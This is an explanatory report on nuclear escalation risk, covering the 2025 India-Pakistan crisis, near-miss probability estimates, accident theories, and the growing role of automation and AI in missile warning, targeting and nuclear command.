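At 9.15 on the morning of 10 May 2025, Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart on their hotline, and nobody picked up. India officially says the officer was in meetings, but the political scientist Christopher Clary suspects that the government was deciding what he should say. Meanwhile Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, carried messages between the two governments. The officers spoke at 1.15 that afternoon and agreed on a ceasefire at 3.30. Clary estimates that the fighting killed fewer than 200 people, many of them in shelling along the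 Line of Control.

### How near was nuclear use in 2025?

President Donald Trump said he had stopped a nuclear war. General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior military officer, called it far-fetched to suggest that either India or Pakistan had been close to using nuclear weapons. Clary's view is closer to Chauhan's. Open nuclear threats were rarer than in many earlier crises between the two countries, and there is almost no evidence for the most alarming rumour, that India had bombed a nuclear storage site at Kirana Hills.

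On 8 May Vice President JD Vance said the war between India and Pakistan was none of America's business. The next day, after receiving intelligence that officials called alarming, he telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation. Nobody has said publicly what the intelligence was. The heaviest strikes came after the call, so they cannot explain it. The intelligence may have concerned preparations to fire conventional missiles, but Clary doubts that this alone would have changed American policy so abruptly. He thinks Pakistan may have changed the readiness of its nuclear forces.

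Early on 10 May, Pakistan's military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. Within about three hours, the defence minister said that no meeting was scheduled. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio was already on the telephone, and the announcement looks more like a signal to Washington than a step towards a launch.

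The strike on Nur Khan air base is the better reason for worry. The base is little more than a kilometre from the offices that plan Pakistan's nuclear operations, and an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the army had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. He had an interest in making India look reckless, but the problem he described is real. Posen identified the same problem in the 1980s, when ordinary naval operations threatened Soviet missile submarines. The chance of a deliberate nuclear attack was probably remote on 10 May, but several more nights of strikes on air bases and command posts could have increased it.

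India and Pakistan both declared victory, and their accounts of the fighting still conflict. Pervaiz (2026) compares the two accounts in *One Year After Pahalgam* because each government may rely on its own version in the next crisis.

### Two missiles that went astray

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force tracked it, and the next evening the military announced the intrusion and demanded an explanation. India had a hotline to Pakistan's military but did not use it to warn of the missile. India said nothing publicly until 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. It later dismissed three officers for departing from procedure.

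In November of the same year, during one of Russia's largest missile attacks on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. The Associated Press, citing an American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but later withdrew the story. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also blamed Russia. Whether the missile was Russian mattered because Poland belongs to NATO, whose members treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

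Poland raised the readiness of some units and began to investigate. Within hours President Joe Biden said the missile's path made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile that had missed its target.

These two incidents ended quietly partly because nobody had to decide within minutes. The BrahMos also crossed the border when a ceasefire in Kashmir had held for a year, so an unprovoked Indian attack made little sense. Three years later, India was deliberately firing the same type of missile at Pakistan. If one had gone astray on the night of 9 May 2025, Pakistan would have had no reason to think it was an accident.

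### What happens after a trigger

A handful of cases can support almost any theory, so political scientists also use the International Crisis Behavior Project's dataset, *Version 16*, which covers 512 crises between 1918 and 2021. In this dataset, an incident counts as a trigger if it makes a government believe that its basic values are threatened, that it has limited time to respond and that fighting has become more likely.

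*Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) covers 300 crises from 1963 to 2019, using an extended version of these data. It records whether the trigger, the target's response and the challenger's next move were violent. Targets were more likely to respond without violence to a non-violent trigger when the challenger spent heavily on its military or had many allies, presumably because its restraint did not look like weakness. Governments also held back more when they had an ally with many other commitments, which would not want to be dragged into a war.

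These results deserve some caution because the data confirmed only five of the study's eighteen hypotheses, and two findings were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They had expected restraint to work best when the side showing it had a great deal at stake. Instead, governments were more likely to answer violence with violence when the stakes were low. The researchers speculate that a government hits back more readily when it expects the fighting to stay small. In 36 crises, including the 2014 firing across the India-Pakistan border, the governments involved saw no grave threat, yet the trigger, the response and the next move were all violent.

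That explanation fits South Asia well. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes the end of past crises to "mutual confidence", meaning each side's belief that the other will not force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear war. But Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* notes that both countries believe their crises will stay below the nuclear level, and that India's responses to terrorism have grown. The confidence that helps India and Pakistan end crises probably also makes them more willing to start one.

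The data cannot show why most incidents do not set off a crisis, because they include only the incidents that did, with no ignored incidents for comparison.

### When an incident becomes dangerous

Expecting an attack makes an incident much more dangerous, for the same reason that it makes a false alarm more believable. Having time to investigate does not reliably prevent escalation. Austria waited 25 days after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand before it sent Serbia an ultimatum, and India waited 12 days in 2019 and 15 in 2025 before it struck Pakistan. Both governments used the time to prepare, not to wait for evidence that might change their minds. Time helped after a missile landed in Poland in 2022 because the government wanted to know whose it was, and the answer could remove the reason to fight.

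Ambiguity about intent can worsen a crisis or help contain it. Pakistan disguised its troops at Kargil and issued denials in 2025, which made its behaviour harder for India to interpret. But uncertainty about the missile that landed in Poland gave governments a reason to wait. Ambiguity seems to help leaders who want to avoid escalation and to do little for those who have already decided who is guilty.

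A channel for explanation helps only if both sides use it. Kosygin had a telephone line to Beijing in 1969 but could not get through to China's leaders. India had a line to Pakistan in 2022 but did not use it to explain an accidental missile launch, though the explanation was simple. In 2025, four hours passed before Indian and Pakistani officers spoke, and an American had to carry messages in the meantime.

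Leaders can still hold back after publicly committing to retaliate, though such commitments should make the next trigger more dangerous. Two days after the ceasefire, Modi promised that India would answer any further terrorist attack on its own terms and would not give in to nuclear blackmail, but this left him to decide which attacks required an answer. That November, a car bomb killed more than a dozen people near the Red Fort in Delhi. The Indian cabinet called it terrorism but did not blame Pakistan, and India launched no strikes.

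## What do near misses say about the probability of nuclear war?

Every crisis and false alarm since 1945 has ended without a nuclear war, which some people take as proof that safeguards work and others as proof that the world has needed luck. Near misses show that safeguards can fail in ways nobody expected, but they are a poor basis for estimating the probability of nuclear war. Published estimates range from about 0.02 per cent to several per cent a year, mostly because nobody knows what leaders would do in situations that have rarely or never arisen.

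### Safeguards or luck?

Weiner (2023) describes two readings of near misses. One is that deterrence "fails safe", meaning that when something goes wrong, technical checks work, calmer judgment prevails and leaders decline to launch. The other is that these good outcomes were partly coincidence.

In 2014, Chatham House, a London research institute, argued that luck had helped avert nuclear war. It found that individuals had prevented nuclear use on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol or political guidance. Disobedience is an unreliable safeguard because it can also make a crisis worse, as it did when Soviet officers shot down a U-2 over Cuba.

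Sceptics think most of the alleged close calls did not come close to nuclear war. Tertrais (2017) reviews the cases since 1945 in *"On the Brink"—Really?* and concludes that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons behaved prudently. Gavin (2020) writes in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

The sceptics are often right about individual cases. Officers dismissed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 without coming near a launch, and nobody has found a sign that Moscow considered attacking in November 1983. But the fact that careful people were in charge is less reassuring, because other people might have been. If nine in ten officers would have dismissed a certain kind of alarm, there would still be about a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten such alarms would reach an officer who believed it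 (1 − 0.9^10). That would not be enough to start a war, since others would have to believe the alarm too, but it would be much more dangerous than the known incidents.

In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) also argues that overconfidence is dangerous. He challenges the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution, and finds that overconfidence about controlling crises is especially strong in France. If leaders conclude from past escapes that they can manage a crisis, they may take bigger risks in the next one.

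People can also credit luck to avoid crediting someone they disagreed with. Nautilus quotes Dean Acheson's remark that "plain dumb luck" got the world through the Cuban crisis. Acheson had wanted to bomb the missile sites, so he had a reason to credit luck instead of Kennedy.

### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow provided a theory to support the pessimistic reading in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He argued that serious accidents are rare but unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little time to intervene. A university is complex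 but loosely coupled, so it can absorb surprises. When a system has both properties, he thought, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one before anybody understands what is happening.

High reliability theorists, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, are more hopeful. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited leaders who put safety first, backups for important parts, constant training, staff with the authority to act on what they see, and a habit of learning from mistakes.

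Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety*. He expected these forces to be a hard case for Perrow's theory, because they had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and had never started an accidental war. Sagan looked for evidence on the points where the theories disagree, such as whether backups made the forces safer and whether the organisations learned from errors. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

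In one of his examples, a precaution against false alarms created a new way for one to happen. The Air Force kept a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber flying near the radar base at Thule so that, if the base went silent, the crew could say whether it was under attack or had only lost its communications. In 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed near the base, and the conventional explosives in its bombs went off. Bennett notes in *Historical Case Study* that a nuclear explosion so close to the base could have set off a false alarm of attack.

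Sagan also thought that secrecy and the fear of blame kept organisations from learning. The investigation of Petrov, for example, would not have encouraged the next officer to report a fault.

The opposing view has some support. Bennett counts 36 American accidents involving nuclear weapons, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because it predicts an eventual disaster but gives no date, so a long period without one doesn't contradict it. Each near miss includes both a failure and a recovery, and the two theories differ in which they emphasise. Sagan's findings are a reason not to treat safeguards as independent when estimating probabilities, just as warning sensors that share a computer shouldn't be treated as independent.

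### What 77 quiet years rule out

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, so rival powers have had them for 77 years. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of at least one in 77 years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 93% |
| 1% | 54% | 46% |
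| 4% | 96% | 4% |
| 10% | 99.97% | 0.03% |

The record makes high annual probabilities of nuclear war implausible. If the chance were 3.8 per cent a year, 77 years without a nuclear war would happen only one time in twenty (0.962^77 ≈ 0.05). At 95 per cent confidence, the record is therefore compatible with any annual chance up to about 4 per cent.

The record gives little evidence for choosing between rates below that level. Someone who began by thinking 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely to be the true rate would now favour the lower one by only two to one (93 to 46). Yet the difference matters a great deal to anyone who expects to live another fifty years.

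The formula also wrongly assumes that the danger is the same every year and that one year does not affect the next. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, has done much of the work on this question. His *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* suggests that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than 10 per cent of all the risk between 1955 and 2021. If so, it was at least 80 times as dangerous as an average month. Hellman still uses a constant rate for the future, because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

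An average annual probability of nuclear war is defensible, but a near miss can raise or lower the risk in the years after it. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line after the Cuban missile crisis, which probably made later crises a little safer. In South Asia, India's military responses to terrorism have grown from one crisis to the next.

Whether the annual chance of nuclear war is rising or falling matters most over long periods. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* points out that even a very low annual chance leads to near-certain catastrophe over enough years if it doesn't fall. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every twenty years, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 25 per cent.

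### Hellman's chain of steps

Engineers estimate the risk of disasters that have not happened by studying partial failures. Hellman's example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents before July 2000. Its tyres had failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. Anyone who had studied these failures could have seen that the clean record was misleading. The crash in July 2000 began with a burst tyre that ruptured a tank.

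Hellman applied this method to nuclear war in 2008. He explains the calculation in Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. He regards the result as a lower bound because he considered only one route to war, a crisis over Cuba.

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could cause a Cuban crisis | 6% a year | Three events in 50 years |
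| It becomes a major crisis | 1 in 3 | One of the three did |
| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Participants' opinions of 1962, adjusted |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | Hellman's judgement |
| All four | 0.02–0.5% a year | Multiplication |

The three events were the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Whether the last two belong on the list makes little difference to the estimate. Three events in 50 years, one in three of which led to a crisis, is one crisis in 50 years, and adding more events that came to nothing would give the same answer. A single crisis is very little data, so at 95 per cent confidence the true average could be anything from one every 9 years to one every 2,000 years.

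The third step affects the result most, and it depends on whose estimate of the risk in the Cuban crisis one accepts. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put them at about 1 per cent. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because Kennedy's advisers knew little about the Soviet nuclear weapons in and around Cuba. That is a good reason to think Bundy was too optimistic, but it doesn't show by how much. With Bundy's 1 per cent, the final range would be 0.002 to 0.01 per cent a year.

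By 2021 Hellman had settled on a simpler estimate of roughly 1 per cent a year, by which he meant anything from a third of a per cent to 3 per cent. He thought 10 per cent was too high because the world had survived 66 years of deterrence, and 0.1 per cent too low because it implied that the world could expect to go about a thousand years, and get through some fifteen crises like the Cuban one, before a nuclear war.

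The upper limit is sound, but the lower one assumes an answer to the disputed question of how likely each crisis is to lead to nuclear war. Fifteen crises in a thousand years produce a risk of 0.1 per cent a year if each has about a 7 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, but only about 0.015 per cent a year if each has a 1 per cent chance.

Hellman supports his view of the danger with guesses about particular incidents. He suggests that B-59 had roughly a 25 per cent chance of firing its nuclear torpedo, since one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. In Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an American general's order that risked combat with Russian troops at Pristina airport. Because one of the two generals thought the risk worth taking, Hellman proposes 50 per cent as a first estimate of the chance that another officer would have obeyed. Counting how many officers favoured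 the risky action is a very crude way to estimate a probability, especially for B-59, where the witnesses disagree.

The war in Ukraine led Hellman to a much higher figure. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the earlier danger to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the danger during the war to playing once a year. With a six-shot revolver, that would be a rise from about 1 per cent a year to about 17 per cent. The chance of disaster in the first three years of the war would then have been 42 per cent. The fact that none occurred is only weak evidence that he was wrong.

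### A model of false alarms

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) examines a different route to nuclear war, in which an American or Russian leader launches missiles because of a false alarm. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would lead to a disaster. In quiet times, a mistaken launch would require two sensors to report an attack, officers to take the report to the leader, and the leader to give the order. In a crisis, an alarm from one sensor could be enough if nobody explained it in time.

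The researchers gave each input a range, because nobody knows the true values. A computer then picked values at random from the ranges 10,000 times and calculated the risk each time. The preprint of their paper gives these inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| First-level alarms | 43 to 255 a year, from American records of 1977–83 |
| Second-level alarms | None or two a year, from the same records |
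| Chance of a US-Russian crisis | 0–6% a year, most likely 2% |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days |
| Chance that a leader fires on a false alarm in quiet times | 33% on average |
| Chance that a leader fires on a false alarm in a crisis | 50% on average |

The median result was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. When the researchers assumed that leaders never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 per cent and the mean to 1 per cent.

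The last two inputs are startling, but they reflect a lack of data more than any knowledge of how leaders behave. No leader has ever launched missiles because of a false alarm. For events that have never happened, the model starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then adjusts for the occasions when the event could have happened but did not. After *n* such occasions, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). Barrett and colleagues knew of one alarm in quiet times that had led a leader to consider launching, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, so the estimate is one in three. They knew of none in a crisis, so the estimate is one in two. If Yeltsin's chance of firing in 1995 was well below one in three, the true risk in quiet times is probably lower than the model's estimate.

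The time available for a decision also matters a lot. In the version where only crises are dangerous, keeping both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts cuts the median risk to a tenth, because officers would have longer to explain an alarm. The number of false alarms matters less than one might expect, because fewer alarms mean fewer chances to see officers dismiss one, and the model therefore assumes that each alarm is less likely to be dismissed.

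Barrett and colleagues checked their result against the 37 years that they thought the warning systems had been in place. The test was easy to pass, because that record could rule out only an average risk above 8 per cent a year. They also noted that their median was close to Hellman's estimate, but this is only limited support because they took their figures for the chance of a crisis from his work. Hellman's estimate is also broader, covering every cause of nuclear war between the two countries, while theirs covers only false alarms. They advised readers to give more weight to the ranges than to any single number.

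### What the record leaves out

Better models would be of limited help because the list of near misses is unreliable. There is no generally accepted definition of a close call. Bennett, whose criteria are deliberately broad, finds twelve occasions when leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons and thirteen when they might have been used by accident or without authorisation. The second group includes the Cuban crisis, which he counts once although it contained about a dozen separate incidents. It also includes Britain's Falklands War of 1982, because British ships carried nuclear weapons into the area, but leaves out the alarm of June 1980, when American bomber crews started their engines. Historians who agreed on all the facts could still cut the combined list to three or four cases or make it several times longer, depending on how strict their criteria were.

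Governments also have strong reasons to hide their mistakes. Bennett points out that most known cases are American partly because the United States has declassified the most documents. Outsiders know much less about near misses in Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and some of these countries would have less time to check a warning. There have therefore almost certainly been more close calls than are publicly known.

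Descriptions of the known cases, by contrast, probably exaggerate the danger, because people tend to dramatize stories about the end of the world. Bennett and Nautilus both repeat the version of the B-59 story in which Arkhipov's refusal stopped a launch, and Hellman's 25 per cent estimate starts from a similar version. A retelling can thus become an input to a model and be mistaken for data.

We also can't observe the cases that ended in disaster. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, Pelopidas (2020) argues that scholarship on nuclear weapons suffers from a survivability bias. Suppose there were a thousand worlds like this one, each with a 1 per cent chance of all-out nuclear war every year. After 77 years, about 460 would have avoided one. Historians in those worlds would see only near misses, and some would conclude that deterrence was safe.

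Researchers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence from the absence of nuclear war since 1945, but the problem is worst for wars that would leave few people to study them. If one side fired a few tactical nuclear weapons, many people would survive to study the war. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore fairly good evidence that such limited wars are rare, but weaker evidence that the largest ones are.

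## Where are machines already part of nuclear and military decisions?

No government has admitted to letting a machine order a nuclear launch on its own. The closest known case is a Soviet system called Perimeter, which seems to have still relied on people for the last step. Machines do much of the work that comes before a launch decision, especially in missile warning. Militaries use AI most extensively in conventional war, and in 2026 the US military used it to find and rank targets in Iran.

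### What Perimeter did

The Soviet Union designed Perimeter, which Western writers call "Dead Hand", to retaliate even if an American strike had killed the country's leaders. Viktor Surikov, who spent three decades working on Soviet missiles, explained the worry behind it in a 1993 interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). He said well-informed leaders did not trust their communications, launch systems and missiles to survive an attack and respond effectively. He thought Soviet plans therefore relied on pre-emption, whereas Podvig thinks Soviet forces planned to absorb an attack.

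*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter as a system that, once someone had switched it on, monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the sensors registered one, the system tested its link to the leadership. If the link was dead, launch authority passed to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes an account in which the system also shut down if the link still worked and there were no further signs of attack for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour. In that account, the person in the bunker might have been a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.

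To retaliate, the bunker would launch special command missiles. According to *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), these would radio the launch order in flight to every surviving missile in a silo or submarine.

Former Soviet officials disagree about whether a fully automatic version ever existed. Surikov said he and his staff had designed one, in which the sensors would automatically launch the command missiles if the leaders were dead or out of contact. Two of his superiors approved it, but Marshal Akhromeyev rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized". Yet Korobushin had told the interviewer months earlier that the system existed. Most of the testimony fits together if the Soviet Union rejected the automatic trigger but kept the command missiles and the bunker. This account is reconstructed from memories, though,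 and no published document confirms it.

In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter existed and was still on duty. According to Ryabikhin, its present capabilities are unknown and the claim that it runs on AI software is unconfirmed.

Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build it, argued that a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he died. The system's secrecy somewhat supports his argument, because a system the United States didn't know about could reassure Soviet leaders but couldn't deter an American attack. No public evidence shows that any leader used it this way.

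### NC3, function by function

| Function | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Partly automated; AI filters in development | Highly automated, including the threat level |
| Intelligence analysis | AI in conventional operations; nuclear role uncertain | Little public evidence |
| Planning | AI in conventional operations; nuclear role uncertain | Little public evidence |
| Communications | Some AI for cybersecurity | Computerised transmission of launch orders |
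| Launch authority | The president | Codes from two of three officials, with Perimeter as a backup |

China is missing from the table because so little is public. According to Ryabikhin, only Russia and the United States had full-scale missile warning systems in 2019, and the other nuclear states were still developing theirs. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that how each country is bringing AI into its military is a well-kept secret.

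**Early warning.** According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), American systems detect and track possible missiles semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to determine whether it is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has also announced plans for software that would combine data from satellites, radars and other sources to find connections that analysts might miss.

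A filter like Northrop's might have screened out the false alarm caused by the moonrise at Thule in 1960. It would have helped much less in November 1979, when the false attack came from software written to imitate a real one. Officers caught that error by comparing NORAD's analysis with data direct from the sensors. Software that merged all the data into a single picture would remove this check unless officers could still see the original data.

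Russia has gone further in automating its warnings. Ryabikhin writes that the designers of its satellite warning system planned a visual channel through which an operator would help assess a launch, but later dropped it. They argued that highly qualified experts write and test the algorithm, while an operator has less training and may be affected by emotion. The system now raises the threat level automatically. The operator reports through a separate channel that the system has issued a warning, and can argue that the warning is an error and should go no further. An officer in Petrov's position could therefore still object, but the warning would go out without his approval.

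**Intelligence analysis and planning.** The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in 2024 about the opportunities and risks of AI in nuclear command. When War on the Rocks asked them in 2026 how far this use of AI had progressed, they said nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was prioritising AI for conventional planning, intelligence, operations and office work.

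The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* gives a more alarming account. It argues from government documents, contracts and commanders' statements that AI is entering "left of launch" work, which means predicting an enemy missile launch and finding ways to prevent it. Contracts and statements of intent are weaker evidence than a system in service, so Scharre and Depp are probably closer to present practice. But it may not matter much to the other side whether the AI is nuclear or conventional, because software that locates mobile missile launchers threatens a nuclear deterrent either way, much as NATO's anti-submarine operations did in the 1980s.

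**Communications.** Scharre and Depp give AI for protecting NC3 against cyberattack as their example of progress in nuclear systems. STRATCOM is setting up an alliance with companies and universities to develop NC3 technology, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. This is an invitation to do research and does not put AI into service. Russia's computerised command network, Kazbek, carries launch codes to the missile forces. Ryabikhin writes that a newer version will send orders directly to the launchers and can give some modern missiles new targets in flight. Nothing in his description of this automation requires AI.

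**Launch authority.** In the United States, only the president can order a launch. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase connected to the Kazbek command system, and the missile forces need a code from at least two of them. The United States and China have both said that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked on this policy in the White House, says people sometimes misstate this commitment as a ban on all AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). He thinks AI would greatly help early warning and should be used throughout NC3, but that "pressing the button must stay with the president".

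### The war in Iran

The clearest evidence that militaries use AI comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, intelligence and other data. It grew out of a 2017 project to help analysts search drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes how Maven now turns a detected threat into strike options, and how officers can ask it questions in ordinary language through Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic.

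Before the attack, Maven and Claude reportedly produced hundreds of possible targets, with exact coordinates, and ranked them by importance. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) attributes this to unnamed sources who spoke to the Washington Post. One source said the combination had reduced weeks of planning to nearly real time. The software also assessed the damage after each strike.

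Hours before the bombing began, President Trump barred government agencies from using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to remove it. The company and the Pentagon had been arguing over the technology's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The military kept using Claude, Anthropic's model, in the meantime, and the Pentagon said Google, xAI and OpenAI were possible replacements.

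American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many of the targets beforehand, so this average doesn't show how long anyone had to check each one. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said Maven helped the military hit 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The number of people using Maven rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. But there was no comparable campaign without AI, so nobody can say how much of the speed came from the software.

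Speed did not win the war either. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but nine months later his son was leading the country and Iran was still attacking American forces. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems are built to produce as many valuable targets as possible and do not address whether more strikes lead to strategic success.

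Also on the first day, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike to show the danger of acting on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The warning is reasonable, but the campaign's use of AI does not prove that AI selected the school.

There is also little evidence that AI makes strikes more precise. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American uses of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after the technology was introduced, with no sign that the technology had reduced it. Other changes in the campaign could explain the rise, so the finding is stronger evidence that AI had no large benefit than that it caused harm.

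### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI helps steer individual weapons. Radio jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides use drones that can follow a target on their own for the last part of the flight. If a pilot has already chosen the target, the drone is not strictly an autonomous weapon, but it can't be called off once the link is lost. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says that the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

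### Would a machine's threat be more believable?

Schelling proposed making nuclear threats more credible by leaving something to chance. A government could go further and let a computer decide, so that fear of its own country's destruction would not stop it from carrying out the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether this would make a threat more effective.

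The scenario is set in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has ended. Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, which has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin himself would decide whether to fire. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order, and in the second they also confirm that the automatic system is on.

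Participants in the first experiment were told that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second and third experiments left this out because a real system might allow a human override. The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from those about the ordinary one.

| | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
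|---|---|---|---|
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for using missiles or aircraft anyway | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a nuclear accident | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

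In the first experiment, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported defying Putin, depending on the version. Automation did not significantly increase people's sense of threat from Russia, their support for military spending or their opposition to nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected all three to rise, to the disadvantage of the country making the threat. They suggest that any nuclear threat, automated or not, had already pushed these attitudes close to their limits.

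The MPs' answers are the hardest to explain. The theory was that automation makes people back down by making a threat more believable. The MPs became less willing to resist, but they didn't find the threat any more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. A nine-point difference in a group of 117 is also only about ten people, and MPs who read both versions may have felt prompted to treat them differently.

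The scenario also removes what is probably the biggest difficulty for a government making such a threat, which is getting the opponent to believe it. A real opponent would have to wonder whether the system existed, whether it was on and whether Putin could switch it off, and intelligence agencies might not be able to tell. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an automated threat that people have good reason to believe, and a doubtful one would presumably work less well.

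Schwartz and Horowitz later wrote for a general audience, in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. Only the first experiment clearly found both effects. Each experiment found some advantage for the side making the threat, which is a reason to take the idea seriously, but the results are weak evidence of how a cabinet would respond in a real crisis.

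### Should the United States build a Dead Hand?

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States needs an automatic system of its own. They say hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond to an attack, so a first strike might kill the president or destroy NC3 before anyone could order retaliation. An enemy would have less reason to strike first if it knew that retaliation would come anyway. Submarine-based missiles do not fully solve the problem, because the crews would survive but still need an order to launch.

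Few specialists agree with them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that there is no data from nuclear wars to train such a system on, and that making AI robust against deliberate deception has proved very hard. Schwartz and Horowitz add that hackers might break into the system, and that computers can act too quickly for people to correct them. The stock market recovered from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars in minutes, but a nuclear launch could not be undone.

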